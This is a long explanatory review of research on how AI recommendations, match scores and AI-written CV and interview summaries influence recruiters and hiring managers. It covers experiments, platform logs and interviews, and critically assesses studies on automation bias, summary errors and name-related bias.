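Under moderate bias, participants favoured white candidates at rates close to the AI's, and statistical tests found no difference. The tests could have missed a real difference, because the scenarios were spread over 12 combinations of recommendation and job type, which makes the estimates rough. In one combination, even a 19-point shift from the choices made without AI was not statistically significant.

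The candidates were also equally good by design, so the experiment doesn't show that nine in ten people would pass over a clearly better candidate because an AI recommended someone else. When a screener can't separate four people, using a recommendation to break the tie is reasonable, and as far as she can tell the employer loses nothing. But recruiters face near-ties constantly, particularly around a cut-off, and a bias that only settled ties could still keep a lot of people out of work. It would also be hard to notice. Each participant saw the severely biased AI's recommendations only once, and a recruiter filling one vacancy likewise sees just two recommended names, too few to show a pattern.

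Other features of the study make it unlike a recruiter's job. Participants earned a flat $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work. They would never meet the people they picked or have to justify the choice to a hiring manager. Many had only a little hiring experience, although experience made no significant difference to the results. The scenario without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change. However, when participants later saw neutral recommendations, their choices for well-paid jobs were almost the same as without AI. The four-minute limit was more realistic, because the researchers chose it to allow about a minute for each qualified CV, in line with how quickly recruiters work.

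The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its bias exactly. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, says in the University of Washington's account of it that real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get because it is so sensitive.

### People who thought little of the advice

After the screening, participants said how good the recommendations were and how much they had mattered. Those who called them poor had still largely followed them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they had been with no recommendation.

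Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant, severely biased recommendations changed choices by only 4% on average when the bias followed the usual stereotype, but by 49.3% when it went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar prejudice and resist it, but don't notice an unfamiliar one. That is plausible, though this part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions only after they had made their choices. Either way, a recruiter who sincerely says she doesn't pay much attention to the recommendations may still be influenced by them.

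About half of the participants took an implicit association test before the screening rather than after it. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status, and many employers use it in training on unconscious bias. When participants took it first, their preference for Black candidates for well-paid jobs was 13.0% higher, and for Hispanic candidates 12.7% higher. When the choice was between white and Asian candidates, their preference for Asian candidates for poorly paid jobs was 12.6% lower.

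The University of Washington describes this as bias dropping by 13%, which overstates the results. Taking the test first changed how participants treated the two types of job overall, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The researchers also don't list any change in how closely people followed the AI among the significant effects. The test may have made participants think about stereotypes in general, but an employer shouldn't assume that it would make recruiters rely less on the software.

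### Better AI, less careful recruiters?

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, which averaged about $40, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested everyone's maths, so there was a correct answer for each candidate.

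Recruiters worked either with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters with an AI were told in the instructions how accurate it was. They assessed the first four applications without it and the next eight with it, and learned after each of the twelve whether they had been right. The analysis covers the remaining 32 applications.

Dell'Acqua expected the better of the two imperfect tools to do some harm, and used a simple model to explain why. A recruiter can accept the AI's recommendation or study the application herself, which takes effort. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her and the effort subtracts 0.2. If the AI leaves her 75% sure, accepting its recommendation is worth 0.75 on average. Studying the application always reveals the truth in the model, so it is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and she studies it and decides correctly.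 If a better AI leaves her 85% sure, accepting is worth 0.85, so she stops checking and is wrong 15% of the time, more often than with the less accurate AI.

The recruiters behaved somewhat like this. Those with the 85% tool followed it more often than those with the 75% tool and spent less time on each application. They also made slightly less accurate decisions. The difference was statistically significant when the accuracy measure accounted for recruiters' confidence, but not when it only counted right and wrong decisions.

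Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the paper's results as implying that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the stronger one. Recruiters who accepted everything the stronger tool recommended would have been right 85% of the time. To get down to 74%, they must have overruled it on at least 11 candidates in every 100, losing about 11 more correct answers than they gained. Collins argues that, if anything, they relied on the tool too little.

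His objection also shows a weakness in the model, which assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort will find the right answer. In the experiment, recruiters working alone were less accurate than either tool. Extra effort could still help if they noticed things the AI had missed, but with the weaker tool, their helpful and harmful overrides roughly cancelled out.

Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He is probably right about this task, but it had a single criterion and a known answer for every candidate, and employers rarely have either. A hiring manager wants someone who can do the maths and also explain it to a client, and the recruiter doesn't find out which candidates she was wrong to reject.

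The recruiters in this study would have been more accurate if they had deferred to the AI more, which complicates the usual worry about automation bias. Experienced recruiters were more likely to depart from the AI's recommendations. They did better than inexperienced ones with the weaker tool, but worse with the stronger tool or the perfect one.

### Labels, warnings and explanations

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters were told how often their AI tool was right, and those given the lower figure relied on it less, though it isn't clear that the figure was the reason. Collins points out that the descriptions of the two tools also differed in other ways. The better tool was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that the percentages had no effect and that the difference in recruiters' accuracy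 wouldn't replicate, though he is more confident in the results on time and effort. The practice rounds could also have taught recruiters when to distrust their tool, so an employer that used the same descriptions without the practice might see less benefit.

Noticing a bias may matter more than hearing a general warning. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), the closest earlier study to Wilson's, gave 260 people recommendations that favoured either German or Turkish candidates. According to Wilson and colleagues, participants who noticed the bias relied on the recommendations less. This fits the 4% result for people who faced a familiar stereotype and had dismissed the advice as unimportant. But noticing bias offers little protection against biases that recruiters don't recognise, such as a preference for CVs that a chatbot has polished.

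In the research that Wilson and colleagues review, most of it from outside hiring, some types of explanation reduced over-reliance on AI and others didn't, and explanations were more useful when the task was hard. Neither Wilson's experiment nor Dell'Acqua's tested whether recruiters choose differently when a recommendation comes with reasons. A written reason could help a recruiter catch a mistake if it mentions something she can check in the CV, like the number of years in a job. A fluent paragraph about "strong strategic fit" gives her nothing to check and may just be more persuasive than a score alone.

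*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) summarises an experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from an AI. If a recruiter passes on an AI's opinion in her own words, the next reader may therefore trust it more, taking it for a human one. The experiment also found that personality traits such as extraversion and self-confidence affected how readily recruiters accepted the AI's advice.

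### Recruiters who skip the recommendations

Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency. These recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for suitable candidates and contact about 23 of them per job. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can skip. Between April 2023 and July 2025, they skipped the list in 21,695 jobs and looked at it in 37,070. The recommendations therefore had little chance to influence recruiters in more than a third of jobs.

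Even when recruiters looked at the recommendations, they didn't simply take the top candidates. The evidence is indirect, because the study measured gender balance. It divided the rate at which women in the database were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. In the jobs where recruiters looked at the list, contacting the top candidates on it would have given a ratio of 0.710, but the candidates they contacted had a ratio of 0.854. Most of the difference came from searches they ran after looking at the list, but even the candidates they took from the list had a ratio of 0.791. The search results hid names, photos and gender, so recruiters weren't just choosing candidates by gender.

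Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce fairer lists than either alone, since recruiters who skipped the recommendations reached a ratio of only 0.813. That comparison is shaky because recruiters chose when to look, partly according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed, and the mix of jobs strongly affects the ratio. The software had already drawn up its lists when recruiters made that choice, so differences between its lists reflect differences between the jobs. Its top names had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters looked and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 where they didn't look. This gap of about 0.03 is most of the 0.04 difference between the recruiters' final lists, so looking at the recommendations may have had little effect on gender balance.

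The study has other limits as evidence about influence. It doesn't report what share of the recommended candidates recruiters contacted, or whom they would have contacted for the same job without the list. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The logs do show, at a scale that no experiment matches, that recruiters who have a choice often don't use the recommendations.

Interviews suggest why some recruiters avoid AI recommendations. One technical recruiter told Li and colleagues that she used LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter every day but tried to "skirt the AI functionality" by running her own keyword searches. She worked outside the main technology centres and had done well by hiring people who matched perhaps 75% or 80% of the requirements on paper. When she searched for Python developers, the tool's top match had used the language but had never focused on it. Another recruiter gave up his sourcing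 tool because he could do the same work himself "with a little bit of time".

For *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, Fernandez Cruz (2024) interviewed 42 American recruiters who used AI to find candidates, and found that most followed only some of its suggestions. They knew things about the employer that weren't in the job advert. One legal recruiter said she wouldn't send her best candidate to a conservative law firm if the candidate's LinkedIn profile had a Black Lives Matter banner. Others judged "polish" from profile photos, or used graduation dates to estimate age.

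These recruiters were clearly exercising their own judgement, and some of it was worse than the software's. An employer that uses the number of overrides to prove that its staff make the decisions would consider the law firm example a success. That number is some evidence of who has real authority, but whether overrides help candidates depends on the reasons for them.

### How both findings can be true

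Wilson's participants had almost no basis for choosing except the recommendation. The four qualified CVs were about equally good, the job was often unfamiliar, and nobody had told them what the employer was really like. The recruiters who overruled their software usually had extra knowledge. Six of the recruiters Fernandez Cruz interviewed didn't depart from the listed requirements, and those he describes either knew little about the employer or had strict instructions from the hiring manager. One of them, at a staffing agency, "didn't know much about the firm" and relied on simple keyword searches. A recommendation probably has most influence when a recruiter is filling an unfamiliar job from many similar CVs, which is also when an employer is most likely to want one.

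The tasks also differed. Jobindex recruiters were building a long list of people to contact and could easily add one more, so they could use the recommendations and still look for other people. Wilson's participants had three places for five candidates, so each recommended candidate they accepted took a place from someone else. Their task was closer to screening applicants for a fixed number of interviews.

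Skipping the recommendations also has different effects on different products. Jobindex's manual search had no AI ranking, so a recruiter who skipped the list avoided the software's assessment of candidates. LinkedIn's search tool uses machine learning to order its results, so a recruiter who types in her own keywords still reads the candidates in an order set by the software. The recruiter who tried to avoid the AI told Li and colleagues that websites were removing the options for refining a search by hand.

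Experiments and interviews with recruiters also detect different kinds of influence. Recruiters can describe the times they disagreed with the software, and they tend to remember the ones that worked out. One said that the best hire he ever made was a candidate he had excused from an automated assessment. Recruiters can't report when a score changed their mind without their noticing, but researchers can detect this in experiments by comparing choices made with and without scores.

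Recruiters may also override the software mostly by rejecting candidates it recommended, rather than by advancing ones it ranked low. An HR analyst told Li and colleagues that his company advanced candidates from the top tiers of an automated assessment and rarely reviewed the bottom ones. Recruiters who work this way can't advance a good candidate whose file they never open.

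## Summarising CVs and interviews

A recruiter who opens a candidate's file may first read a summary of the CV or interview. Unlike a match score, which is plainly an assessment, a summary looks like a report of what the candidate wrote or said, though it usually contains an assessment too. Evaluative framing is the part of a summary that judges the candidate's fit, such as "well suited to a leadership role". It often appears in the same paragraph, and in the same confident tone, as facts that a reader can check against the CV, such as "managed a team of six".

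### From recording to scorecard

In this invented example, an interviewer asks a candidate for a payroll job about a project she has led. She answers:

> I can't say I led it, that was Priya, but I did most of the testing when we changed payroll systems. I missed the pension rules for part-timers, so we went live two weeks late. After that I wrote a checklist. I think it cut errors by about a third, though we'd also taken on two more people.

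Speech-recognition software turns the interview recording into a transcript. If a candidate says "I can't say I led it, that was Priya" and the software misses the "t" in "can't", the transcript reads "I can say I led it, that was Priya". The last three words now make little sense, but a model summarising the transcript may leave them out.

Real transcripts contain similar mistakes. For *Towards Smarter Hiring*, Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2025) collected 3,890 answers from mock HR interviews with students who spoke English as a second language, and transcribed them with OpenAI's Whisper. One transcript mentions a project on "life, light fidelity", where the student almost certainly said "Li-Fi", a technology that sends data by light. Other transcripts are full of repeated words and broken sentences, and a reader can't tell whether each came from the speaker or the software. Three HR managers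 and several language models still rated the students' fluency and grammar from the text.

Background noise adds to the problem. Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, describe how Cisco tests the meeting notes its Webex software writes. From a 30-day export of 2,178 meetings, they picked out 254 (12%) whose transcripts were both poor and noisy.

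Software also has to work out who said what. If the interviewer had asked "So you basically ran it?", a summary could wrongly attribute that claim to the candidate. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which classifies errors in summaries of conversations, lists this as speaker misattribution.

The transcript then goes to a language model with a prompt that the vendor or the recruiter has written. Suppose the prompt asks for the candidate's strengths under each heading of the rubric. Going live two weeks late isn't a strength, so the model leaves it out. Anyone who sees only the summary can't tell whether the candidate had no weaknesses or the prompt didn't ask for any. Asking for weaknesses may not be enough. In Maity's study, the better models gave scores close to the HR managers', but they frequently failed to point out mistakes in the answers. Those models date from 2023 or earlier.

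Next, the model selects a few points and shortens them. It can easily turn "I think it cut errors by about a third" into "cut errors by a third" and leave out the two extra staff, who might explain the whole improvement. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of error detection in summaries of financial texts, counts lost qualifiers as a type of hallucination, meaning a claim that the source doesn't support.

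The model may also present its own judgement as a fact about the candidate. Models seem to do something similar even when not asked for an opinion. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined news summaries from 27 models and found that they often contained more framing (emphasis and omission that steer how a reader sees the story) than human-written ones.

The recruiter finally pastes the result into the scorecard:

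> Led a payroll migration. Introduced a checklist that cut errors by a third. Strong attention to detail.

The candidate didn't lead the migration, and she wrote the checklist because she had overlooked a detail, but the hiring manager sees only a three-line summary under the rubric's headings.

A CV summary involves no transcription, but even a faithful one repeats what the CV contains, including anything a chatbot has made up. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) reports an experiment in which software for automatically improving CVs fabricated something in 96.7% of its outputs. The experiment included deliberate traps, so the rate for ordinary applicants could be much lower. Instructing the model not to invent things reduced the amount of fabrication by 86%, and a human check reduced it by 59%.

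### One CV under eight names

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether a candidate's name affects how a model summarises the same CV. They built about 1,000 synthetic CVs from anonymised career histories and filled in each job with task descriptions from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Most of the CVs had five versions with different tasks. The researchers paired each version with three real job adverts and gave it eight names in turn, each suggesting a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. GPT-4o-mini and three models that anyone can download (Gemma, Llama and Qwen) each summarised every combination twice, producing 982,656 summaries.

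The prompt specified four sentences, the first three reporting experience from the CV and the fourth explaining how that experience aligned with the job. It also ruled out gendered pronouns, and 99.6% of the summaries left out the candidate's first name. A recruiter reading a summary would rarely see the name, although it could still have affected the wording.

The factual sentences were mostly accurate, whatever the candidate's name. A checking model, MiniCheck, estimated how likely it was that the CV supported each sentence. The estimates were high, though they fell from the first sentence to the third. One of the researchers read 50 third sentences that MiniCheck had flagged and judged that 40 were fair paraphrases, 7 were mildly embellished and 3 contained invented facts.

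However, a summary can pass this kind of check and still leave out the candidate's best work. In all four models, changing the name altered the vocabulary of the third factual sentence slightly more than it altered the vocabulary of the evaluative sentence, so the name may have affected which tasks the model mentioned. The researchers found that the mix of broad task types, such as managerial or technical, shifted by less than two percentage points. That makes a large effect unlikely, but a model could still have replaced one managerial task with a less impressive one.

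The researchers scored the evaluative sentence with a classifier that rates from 0 to 1 how far a text presents someone as active and in charge, which they call agency. Average scores hardly differed between names. To look for rarer differences, they measured how much the score changed when a model summarised the same CV again under the same name, and found the size of change that only 5% of these reruns exceeded. They then counted how often a different name produced a bigger change. If names had no effect, this would also happen about 5% of the time.

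For GPT-4o-mini, it was. For Gemma, it was nearly 10% for the worst pair of groups, Asian men and white women. The worst pairs for Llama and Qwen reached about 9% and 7.5%. These large changes favoured each group about equally often.

Some of the changes look minor to a human reader. In one of Llama's summaries for a chief executive's job, a candidate with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff", while the same candidate with a Black man's name offered "staff management". The classifier gave the two sentences 0.08 and 0.90 for agency. A hiring manager might not notice any difference, so the classifier's scores alone don't show that the wording matters.

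### What the wording did to simulated decisions

Nghiem and colleagues therefore had two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, act as judges and rate each candidate's fit for the job out of 10. A judge read the CV with the name on it, the evaluative sentence alone, or the whole summary. These results are for summaries written by Gemma, whose evaluative sentences varied most:

| Judge | What it read | CVs whose eight scores spanned 2 points or more | Pairs of names with different outcomes at a cut-off of 6 |
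|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | CV | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | CV | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

The last column is based on the share of name pairs in which one version of a CV reaches the cut-off and the other does not. Eight names make 28 pairs. If *k* of the eight versions reach the cut-off, *k*(8 − *k*) pairs contain one pass and one fail. A CV that passes under seven names and fails under one therefore scores 7/28, or 25%.

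Decisions were much less stable when the judge saw only the evaluative sentence than when the judge saw the CV. Decisions based on the whole summary were about as stable as those based on the CV, slightly more so with one judge and slightly less so with the other. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about a single line of praise copied from a summary than about the whole summary.

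The three factual sentences didn't always counteract the fourth, though. The researchers looked separately at the 10% of cases in which agency varied most between names. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, scores spanned at least 2 points in 15.2% of these cases when it was given the whole summary, compared with 7.2% when it was given the CV. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, which is reasonable, although anchoring may not work the same way in a model as in a person.

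The table also overstates how much of the instability comes from names, because it includes variation that rerunning the software under the same name would have caused. Of the cases where the summary changed a lot under a new name, between 72% and 88% also changed a lot when rerun under an old one. Nghiem and colleagues therefore suggest that employers could summarise each CV twice and send it to a person if the results differ. They estimate that this would catch about three-quarters of the cases sensitive to names, but their figure comes from rerunning each summary under all eight names. Only 5% of single reruns crossed the threshold for agency, while at least 26% of cases were sensitive to names, so one extra run under the applicant's real name would catch at most a fifth of them. Removing the name before summarising the CV would be simpler, though other clues to the candidate's background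 would remain.

The summaries did remove one small bias. When GPT-4o-mini scored the CVs directly, it gave Black and Hispanic women an average of about 5.7 and white men 5.5. When it scored whole summaries, the largest gap between groups was 0.02, probably because it no longer had the candidates' names.

The summaries also made everyone look better. The same judge gave candidates an average score of 5.6 based on their CVs, 7.0 based on Gemma's summaries and 7.8 based on GPT-4o-mini's. The paper barely discusses this increase, but it is much larger than any difference between names. The prompt probably contributed, since it included a question about how the candidate's experience aligned with the job but none about where it fell short. With a cut-off of 6, the average candidate would pass on her summary but not on her CV. A manager who read some candidates' CVs and other candidates' summaries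 would not be comparing them fairly.

All four models were small or are now old, and two of them also served as the judges. No HR professional took part. The researchers think their results are probably a lower bound because real CVs contain more clues to someone's background than a name. But the results could equally be too high for a current employer, since newer models may vary less and managers may not react to small changes of wording the way these judges did.

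### Race, gender and what HR professionals prefer

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, gave their models more freedom by asking for a paragraph of 100 or 200 words on the CV and the candidate's suitability for a role, without asking them to separate fact from judgement. Six models summarised the same CVs under the names of Black and white men and women. In some versions, the researchers also added clubs, awards and volunteering that suggested the candidate's background. Software then measured each summary's length and readability, how positive and opinionated it was, and how favourably it portrayed the candidate.

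Changing the candidate's gender made almost no difference, but changing their race produced a statistically significant difference in up to 20% of tests. Mixtral 8x7B was the most affected model, with differences in an average of 17% of tests, while Command-R showed none.

The paper's discussion presents the 20% as a share of candidates "being depicted in less preferable ways", which the results don't support. Each test compared averages across a large set of CVs, so a significant result could reflect a tiny change in most summaries or a larger one in a few. The measure also ignores which group fared better. The 20% includes CVs with different clubs and awards, which a faithful summary should describe differently.

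Nghiem and colleagues found no meaningful average difference in how positive their summaries were. Their strict format may partly explain this, because it allowed the models only one sentence of judgement and excluded pronouns. But this is a guess, since the two studies used mostly different models and CVs.

Seshadri and colleagues also asked six HR professionals in the United States, Canada and the UK to choose between pairs of summaries, 200 pairs in all. Both summaries in a pair described the same candidate, but one might include figures that the other left out, cover only work experience rather than the whole CV, or emphasise the candidate's own impact rather than the team's. The pairs did not test differences by race. Four of the six professionals preferred summaries with figures, and one preferred summaries without them. Four modestly preferred summaries that covered only work experience.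 Three slightly preferred an emphasis on individual impact, and one strongly disliked it.

The same candidate can therefore look better or worse to a professional depending on how the software summarises her, and professionals disagree about what looks better. The researchers treat this as support for their automatic measures, which detected all three kinds of change. The finding is weaker evidence about race, because the HR professionals never saw the subtler differences that a change of name produced. They also compared two versions side by side without the CV, whereas a recruiter normally sees one version and can open the original. Most of the professionals liked figures, which would favour keeping "a third" in the payroll candidate's summary. Nobody tested whether they would miss the "I think" if it were left out.

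### How often AI notes are wrong

No error rates appear to have been published for AI notes of real job interviews, and the closest measurements come from notes of meetings. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, lists summarising transcripts as one use of AI and recommends checking whether the output is grounded in the candidate's own materials.

Zhong and colleagues tested how well three OpenAI models summarised 114 meetings, which included city council meetings, White House press briefings and 22 internal company meetings. The company meetings are probably the closest of the three types to a job interview. Language models drew up a reference list of the points and decisions in each meeting. Other model runs then broke each summary into claims and compared them with the list. Accuracy is the share of claims in the summary that these runs marked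 as accurate, and coverage is the share of points on the list that the summary mentioned.

| Model | Accuracy, company meetings | Coverage, company meetings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70% | 96% |

Some of the 30% of claims judged inaccurate may have been true, because the judges compared them with the reference list rather than the transcript, so a true statement missing from the list could count as inaccurate. This probably explains part of the low accuracy for the press briefings (42% to 47%), where the summaries made about 1.4 claims for every point on the list. People had at least reviewed the lists for the company meetings. The two judging models' accuracy scores also differed by an average of 11 to 14 percentage points.

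The models differed more clearly in coverage. In company meetings, GPT-4.1-mini missed about one point in six and GPT-5.1 about one in 23. An employer could therefore reduce omissions by choosing a better model, but GPT-5.1 was no more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini.

*MSRS* (2025), a benchmark for answering questions from several documents, includes a much smaller test in which people reviewed 20 meeting summaries by GPT-4o. Seven missed many major details and two contained hallucinations. The sample is too small for either rate to be precise, and better models have since been released. The omissions still matter because a reader who has only the summary cannot tell what is missing.

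Job interviews might be easier to summarise than meetings, since there are often only two speakers and the questions structure the conversation. But small omissions may matter more. Notes of a council meeting can leave out a qualifier and still record the main decision, whereas an interviewer may be listening for the qualifier that shows whether a candidate did something herself or helped someone else do it.

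User satisfaction is a poor measure of how often summaries are wrong. The share of positive ratings for Webex notes rose from about 69% to 81% over two months, but most raters had presumably been in the meeting and could recognise at least some mistakes. A hiring manager who wasn't at the interview can't, and may be just as satisfied with a wrong summary as with a right one.

### Compared with human notes

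The alternative to an AI summary is usually an interviewer's notes, which are selective too. A 45-minute interview runs to roughly 6,000 words, and an interviewer who is also asking questions can write down only a small part of them. She may note what supports her first impression and omit a candidate's hedges, such as "I think", as easily as a model does. If nobody recorded the interview, no one can later check what she left out. Software can at least apply the same headings to every candidate, and it leaves the interviewer free to listen.

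Some evidence suggests that AI reports of interviews can improve hiring. In two experiments described in *Better Together* (2025), finalists whom employers chose using information from AI-led interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from CVs. But only the first group had been interviewed before the final round, so the advantage may come from the extra evidence rather than from how the software summarised it. The researchers expect the advantage to be greatest in early-career technical jobs, where CVs reveal relatively little. The comparison also can't show whether AI reports are better than a human interviewer's notes.

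The strongest argument for AI summaries is that someone can check them against the transcript, though some recruiters admit that they don't open it. Reading a 6,000-word transcript takes about 25 minutes, which loses much of the time the summary was meant to save. Another model can do some of the checking. In the tests reported in *DIAL-SUMMER*, GPT-5 was good at detecting when a summary had missed part of a conversation or distorted a speaker's viewpoint, and somewhat less good at detecting when a summary had credited the wrong speaker.

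Software could also link each line of a summary to its source passage. A manager who clicked on "cut errors by a third" would see the "I think" and the two extra staff within seconds. The delay would be harder to find because the summary omits it, so someone would have to read the rest of the answer. Someone would also have to listen to the recording to learn that the candidate really said "can't", because the transcript doesn't show it.

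## Passing the file from recruiter to hiring manager

A recruiter who has narrowed 400 applications to five sends the hiring manager a few lines about each candidate rather than everything she has, perhaps with a link to the file. In *Organizations* (1958), the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon call this uncertainty absorption, which happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence or the doubts.

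Employers need recruiters to pass on conclusions rather than all the evidence, since a manager who had to read everything might as well do the screening herself. But a bare conclusion gives her no way to judge how well founded it is. If the recruiter writes "strong, though I couldn't tell whether she led the project or helped with it", the manager knows what to ask at the interview. If the recruiter writes only "strong", the same doubt remains, but the manager doesn't know about it.

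Long before they had AI, recruiters passed files to hiring managers without noting their doubts. But a recruiter who had read the CV herself could usually remember her doubts if the manager rang to ask. A recruiter who relied on a score or summary may never have had any, because the software didn't show her what was uncertain, so she may only be able to tell the manager that the score was high.

### From a score to a recommendation

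In this invented example, software gives a payroll candidate's CV a match score of 71%, and the applicant tracking system labels every score of 70% or more a "strong match".

| Where it appears | Wording | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring software | "71% match" | Which parts of the CV earned the score |
| List of candidates | "Strong match" | That the score was barely above the boundary |
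| Recruiter's note | "She is a strong candidate for the payroll role" | That "strong" described the wording of her CV |
| Email to the hiring manager | "Strong payroll background, worth meeting" | That the assessment came from software |
| Hiring manager to a colleague | "Our recruiter recommends her" | What the recommendation rests on |

A "strong match" label that starts at 70% groups candidates who scored 71% and 95%, but separates candidates who scored 69% and 71%. In Privacy International's test of Talenteria, scores for identical copies of one CV differed by more than 1.5 points out of 10, so the same CV could get two different labels if the boundary fell between its scores. An advantage of labels is that they keep a hiring manager from preferring a candidate with 73% to one with 71% because of a difference that probably means nothing.

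When a recruiter rewrites a match score as "strong candidate," she turns a measure of how closely a CV resembles a job description into a judgment about a person. She may believe both the score and the judgment, but she has learned nothing new about the candidate in moving from one to the other.

The manager can't tell from the email whether "strong" came from the software, the CV or a half-hour phone call. She would probably give these sources different weight if she knew. Recruiters often speak to candidates before presenting them, so she may well assume this one did.

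The hiring manager may also know the recruiter. If the last four people the recruiter recommended turned out well, the manager has good reason to trust the fifth recommendation, provided the recruiter reached it in the same way. If the recruiter read the first four files closely but only reworded an AI summary for the fifth, her record is weak evidence about this candidate. The recruiter's name alone may make the recommendation more persuasive, as the experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggested, though their participants were recruiters and a hiring manager might react differently.

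A recruiter can also use the handover to reduce the influence of an AI output. She can leave out a score she distrusts, or write that a candidate scored badly because the software misread a two-column CV. To do this, she needs to know something about the candidate from a source other than the score.

### When the score stays a number

Some recruiters pass on the match score as it is, next to their comments. Managers can compare the scores more easily than the comments. For example, one candidate might have a score of 82% and the comment "some experience with clients", while another has 74% and "excellent with clients".

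Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, tested whether this affects people's choices. Across 21 experiments with over 23,000 participants, they asked people to choose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. They then varied which of the two qualities appeared as a number. In 20 of the experiments, people leaned towards the option that was better on the quality shown as a number. The researchers call this quantification fixation. (The remaining experiment tested a possible explanation.)

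In one experiment, 2,000 people imagined choosing which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer was more likely to advance through the ranks (95% against 80%), and the other was more likely to stay with the company (90% against 70%). Some participants saw one or both of these likelihoods in words instead of numbers, such as "almost certain" for 95% and "likely" for 70%. The researchers gave them a key to what each phrase meant, so everyone had the same information.

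| What participants saw | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both qualities in words | 32.7% |
| Both qualities as numbers | 27.9% |
| Only the chance of advancing as a number | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying as a number | 21.8% |

The first two results don't differ significantly, so using numbers made little difference by itself. Giving a number for one quality and words for the other doubled the share who chose the engineer more likely to advance, from 21.8% to 44.2%.

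The effect also appeared when both formats were familiar. Another 1,000 people chose between two candidates for a summer internship, one with a better calculus grade and the other with a better management grade. When the management grades were percentage ranges and the calculus grades were letters, 83.8% chose the candidate who was better at management. When the researchers swapped the formats, 68.9% did.

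In a third experiment, participants hired one of two real people who had already played a series of online games, and earned a bonus for each question that person had got right in a trivia game. They could see how both candidates had done in a maths game and in a game about angles, with one game's results shown as scores out of 10 and the other's as partly filled bars. Participants chose the candidate with the better maths score 66.5% of the time when they saw the maths scores as numbers, and 54.5% of the time when they saw the angles scores as numbers. Maths scores predicted trivia performance better, so participants earned about 6% less when the angles scores were the ones shown as numbers.

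Numbers can therefore improve a decision if they measure the more useful quality, but a match score may not do so. It can rise because a candidate repeated phrases from the advert, whereas a comment such as "excellent with clients" might come from someone who watched her work with clients.

Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to numbers being easier to compare. In line with this, the effect was weaker when they used awkward numbers, such as 51/68 instead of 75/100, and among people who felt less comfortable with numbers.

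The participants were mostly online volunteers rather than hiring managers, and they chose between two options with very little information about either. A manager who has interviewed both finalists knows much more, so the format probably matters less to her. The experiments are closer to the earlier step of choosing whom to interview from a shortlist. They also apply only while the score is still a number. The promotion experiment suggests that the score loses the advantage it had as a number once the recruiter has turned 82% into "strong match". The change also removes the manager's best clue that software produced the score.

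### What recruiters pass on

Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 for *Resume-ing Control*. The recruiters, most of whom were sure that they made the decisions, described several handovers like these. One uses an AI note-taker in all his interviews. He asks its chatbot to summarise the candidate's answers and list the candidate's questions word for word. "I can stick that in there for the hiring manager," he said. The transcripts are available too, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to review them.

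Another recruiter tells the software what to look for, such as a candidate's experience with enterprise-level clients, and enters the result in the scorecard. The scorecard shows the result but not the request that produced it. If the candidate talked for 30 minutes about small clients and two minutes about a large one, the hiring manager might read only about the large one. A director of recruitment said his firm's interview tool doesn't make decisions and is "just transcript only", but he also described prompting it to collect everything a candidate had said about pay.

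Surati and colleagues interpret these accounts as recruiters handing over control with little oversight. That is plausible, but the quotations don't quite establish it. The recruiter with the note-taker was in the interview, so he could recognise a serious mistake if he read the summary before filing it, but he didn't say whether he does. The hiring manager wasn't there, so the same summary is riskier once the recruiter passes it on.

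The recruiter who moves bot-approved applicants on "almost blindly" said she does so because "they have passed the bot". Interviewers presumably see these applicants as people the recruiter has put forward. Unless she tells them how she chose, they have no reason to suspect that nobody has read the CVs.

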